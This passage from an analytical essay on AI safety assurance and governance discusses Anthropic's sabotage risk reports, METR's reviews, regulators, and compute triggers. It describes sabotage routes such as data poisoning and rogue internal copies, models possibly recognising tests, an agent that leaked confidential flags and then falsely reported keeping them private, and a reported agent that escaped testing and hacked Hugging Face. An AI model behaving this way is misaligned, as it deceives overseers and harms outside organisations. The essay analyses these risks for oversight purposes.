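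The original plan was to make three largely independent arguments: the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, wouldn't want to, and would get caught if it tried. None of them quite worked. Without monitoring, current models can "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that some unusual situation would make a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the monitoring it would need to guarantee catching a model that attempted sabotage.

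The team instead listed nine routes to disaster and argued against each, using a few dozen smaller claims. Most of the work was finding out from people across the company who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The team discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the routes. The work took about six months. Customers had been using Opus 4, released in May 2025, for months before Anthropic published its argument that this was safe.

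An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the report and agreed with its conclusion. METR's later reviews have been more critical. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognize the tests as artificial. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small staff survey, and Anthropic made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. Gleave had asked for such predictions in Seoul. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

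In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had, among other things, counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Here too, the additional evidence METR needed emerged after release.

Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming but credited the company for volunteering it.

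The reviewers depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is similar to what Krakovna had asked for, but the developer and an informed outsider could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

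### Whether release should wait

Krueger would stop and improve the methods of assurance before deploying anything more. According to FAR.AI, the Seoul panelists wanted much better standards but didn't call for delaying releases until those standards were in place.

The argument for carrying on is that developers learn things from use that they can't learn otherwise. Anthropic's researchers had worked on such safety cases for more than two years, partly with hypothetical models, and Bowman said that working with a real model changed their focus dramatically. Public use also provides far more trials than any laboratory could run, under the conditions that matter. This approach is reasonable for an airline's agent that sometimes issues the wrong refund, because somebody will notice the mistake and the airline can correct it. Rabanser's thresholds suit such cases well, because a company can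 start with supervised work and give the agent more freedom as the evidence improves.

Krueger's case is stronger for harms that people can't see or can't undo. A trial without incidents is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure, and the sabotage covered in Anthropic's reports is the kind that could make a later disaster more likely. A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence that there is no hidden backdoor. If the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it. METR's reliance on the record after release is a problem for the other side, because that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release.

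Waiting also poses a problem because Krueger didn't say what would end the wait. His answer on how much assurance is enough gives developers no standard to meet, and a company that stopped alone would leave competitors to continue. To be workable, his position would need something like Gleave's standard as the condition for restarting, with a stated failure rate and tests that outsiders can check.

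Checking a model at public release may also be too late. METR's March review lists eight routes to sabotage, and at least six of them, including poisoned training data and a rogue copy running on the company's own computers, could begin while only the developer's staff are using the model. For those dangers, a developer would need its evidence ready before using the model internally.

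## Who should set the rules and what should trigger them

Trager's doubts about finding a clear danger threshold also shaped his view of politics. In the Vienna transcript, *Current Issues in AI Safety*, he says governments could act on a clear threshold because nobody wants to walk off a cliff. If safety instead trades off against performance, the effect of a safety improvement depends partly on how people then use the system.

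A developer can use a safety improvement to get more performance, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If a company halves the chance that its agent causes damage on any one task, then gives it four times as many tasks, the expected damage doubles. Trager concluded that technical fixes can't be the full answer while this trade-off between safety and performance remains, and that "we really need governance".

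If governments act most readily on clear lines, the trade-offs that make governance necessary also make it hard to achieve. Trager wanted technical researchers to build tools that would help.

### Verification and computing providers

He would probably start with verification, or ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Many people in the field fear that countries will race to build powerful AI and leave no time to make it safe. Countries could agree to hold back, but each would need to know that the others were equally limited and that no outsider could overtake them all.

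Trager added that verification has to be designed around what the parties have promised. Checking a cap on the size of training runs, for instance, would require evidence about chips and data centres, while checking a promise to test models before release would require evidence about the tests. He saw little work of this kind, although it seemed critical given the dangers people described to him.

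Trager also proposed that companies that rent out computing power could refuse customers who raise red flags, just as a bank may decline a suspicious card payment. He thought this could be effective for governing civilian AI internationally. Researchers would have to find out what a provider can learn about a customer's work from the signals it already receives, and what more it could learn if its user agreement required customers to supply information. His group at Oxford had started a project on this with a couple of graduate students.

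The scheme would work better for customers who rent their computers than for a company such as Google, which owns its data centres and would be judging itself. Providers would also need a common list of warning signs, or a customer refused by one could go to another with looser rules. Somebody with authority over all the providers would have to write that list.

### Regulators and invited testers

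Two years later, Isabella Duan asked the governance panel in Seoul where countries' approaches to AI are converging and where they still differ deeply. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Casper contrasted the EU AI Office, a regulator that can compel and fine companies, with the UK's institute, a partner that tests models by invitation and whose evaluations are technically voluntary. He said most governance bodies look more like the UK's, while China fits neither model. He worried that countries are copying these few templates too quickly, before anyone knows what will work.

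His description of the AI Office was slightly premature. Developers of the most advanced models have had legal obligations since August 2025, but the Office's enforcement powers did not start until 2 August 2026, four weeks after the panel. According to the European Commission, which the Office is part of, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, and have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

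Even so, the Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its powers when those aren't enough. The EU and UK approaches may therefore look more alike day to day than Casper's contrast suggests, though the difference matters when a company stops cooperating.

Soder, speaking personally, was more comfortable with one kind of convergence, in which governments facing the same uncertainty have all decided to gather information. The UK does this by running its own evaluations and the EU by requiring companies to report. But she shared Casper's unease about uniformity, because if every country adopts identical rules, nobody can find out which ones work.

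The case for letting countries try different rules is weaker for dangers that cross borders, because one country's failed experiment could harm the rest. Countries also learn little from their different rules unless somebody compares the results, which is only possible if they measure similar things.

Ududec said none of this works without deep technical expertise inside government and among independent evaluators. Without it, nobody can read a company's safety report and tell what is well supported, what is missing and what follows from it. For example, a regulator without that expertise could have demanded Anthropic's risk reports and missed the weaknesses METR found in them.

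### Shared methods under different laws

According to Kim, the law behind Korea's institute defines safety in terms of protecting citizens from the risks of AI and maintaining public trust, which ties safety to effects on people rather than to the model itself. Kim sees the institutes converging in their daily work. They no longer think it enough to test a model once before release, and they increasingly use the same basic methods, such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), capability evaluations and incident reports. They are also focusing more on agents' actions than on models' knowledge. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round of joint tests, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission.

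Kim's main evidence was a six-month study with Singapore of how AI agents leak data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is the published report. The two institutes each designed six everyday tasks in which nobody was attacking the agent. In one, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it worked from also recorded that its own side was considering suing the other company.

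Each institute built its own testing software and ran all twelve tasks ten times with each of three models, for a combined 720 runs. A separate model played the user and graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria covering task completion and data protection. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs.

The agents often did well on one list of criteria and badly on the other. In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order demanded details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job every time but never met all the criteria for protecting the data. In another task, an agent told a customer about the confidential risk flags on their account, then reported that it had kept the flags private, so an inspector who read only that report would have passed the agent.

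Kim told the panel that both institutes had concluded that completing a task and keeping data safe are separate matters. The report supports this, but the institutes' scores differed. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35 per cent of Korea's. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round of eleven tasks with a wider gap, in which the best model scored 39 per cent in Singapore and 8 per cent in Korea. The institutes attributed that difference to how each had set up the exercise.

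Kim concluded that cooperation needs shared methods, comparable evidence and trusted channels, but not identical laws. The study supports part of this, since two institutes with different legal starting points worked together and agreed on a useful finding. However, the tests didn't depend on either country's law, and the institutes used the same tasks, models and automatic marker, so their findings are less independent than they seem. The evidence also isn't comparable enough yet to set a legal pass mark. If both countries had required a score of 50 per cent on Singapore's tasks, the same model would have passed in one and failed in the other.

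### Compute thresholds and Kim's alternative

Kim wanted more agreement on what should trigger a mandatory safety evaluation. One common trigger is a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kim said governments use such thresholds because training compute is easy to measure, but that it is a poor indicator of risk. A small specialized model can be dangerous, and the risk from an ordinary model depends on which tools it has and how freely it can act, as well as its size.

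An invented example shows what a threshold can miss. A rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by every token (a fragment of text) in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. If a company connected the model to hospital pharmacy software and let it change prescriptions without asking anyone, a mistake could kill a patient. The training figure would stay the same, even if a thousand hospitals installed the system.

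Kim proposed a trigger that combines compute with five other factors:

- the capabilities the model has demonstrated
- its autonomy
- how widely people deploy it
- the tools it can reach
- how sensitive its domain is

The pharmacy agent would rate high on at least the last four.

Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and so know in advance whether the law will apply. An official can also check the calculation. Demonstrated capability is harder to use as a trigger, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. The model's tools and deployment can also change after release, and a customer may be the one who changes them, so the law would have to specify who is responsible for noticing these changes.

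FAR.AI's account doesn't explain how Kim would weigh the factors. If a model had to exceed the compute threshold and also rate high on the other factors, the rule would still not cover the pharmacy agent. If any one factor were enough, it would cover every appointment-booking assistant in a hospital. A workable version would probably keep compute as an automatic trigger for the largest models and add a few facts that a company can easily declare, such as whether a system can act without approval in a sensitive setting.

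EU law already lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act that include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But exceeding the threshold creates a presumption automatically, while designation requires officials to decide on each model. Designation also covers only general-purpose models, so it could miss the specialized ones Kim had in mind.

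The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which could deal with some of those. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay strengthens Kim's case because the EU will rely for longer on rules about models rather than their uses.

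### What has changed since the Seoul panel

The AI Office has begun the kind of information gathering that Soder described. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Companies have to answer. If they don't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

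In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. One OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the EU AI Office first reviewed documents the companies had volunteered and found them insufficient. That supports Casper's distinction between the two kinds of institution, because a body that works by invitation could only have asked the companies for more.

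The same case partly supports his fear of copying. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, countries that adopt the EU's approach wholesale could adopt the gap too. The Commission seems confident. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. But a recall wouldn't undo a break-in that happened before the model's release.

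On Ududec's point about expertise, the EU has set up a panel of 60 independent scientists to support enforcement, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Whether these experts can adequately judge the companies' answers will depend partly on how much access they get.

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed that by the end of the month each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026),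 there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

The accord adds to the variety that Casper and Soder wanted. Like the UK's arrangement, it is voluntary, but a company hires its own auditor instead of inviting in a government institute. It could also create paying work for the independent evaluators Ududec considers essential. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and needs a clear standard to hold the company to. The accord's control standards aren't due until January, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors first. Even then, standards for internal controls may fall well short of the technical standard Gleave asked for in Seoul. Trager's verification would have to let other countries check that the United States is holding back, but the accord gives them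 no way to do so because all six signatories are American.
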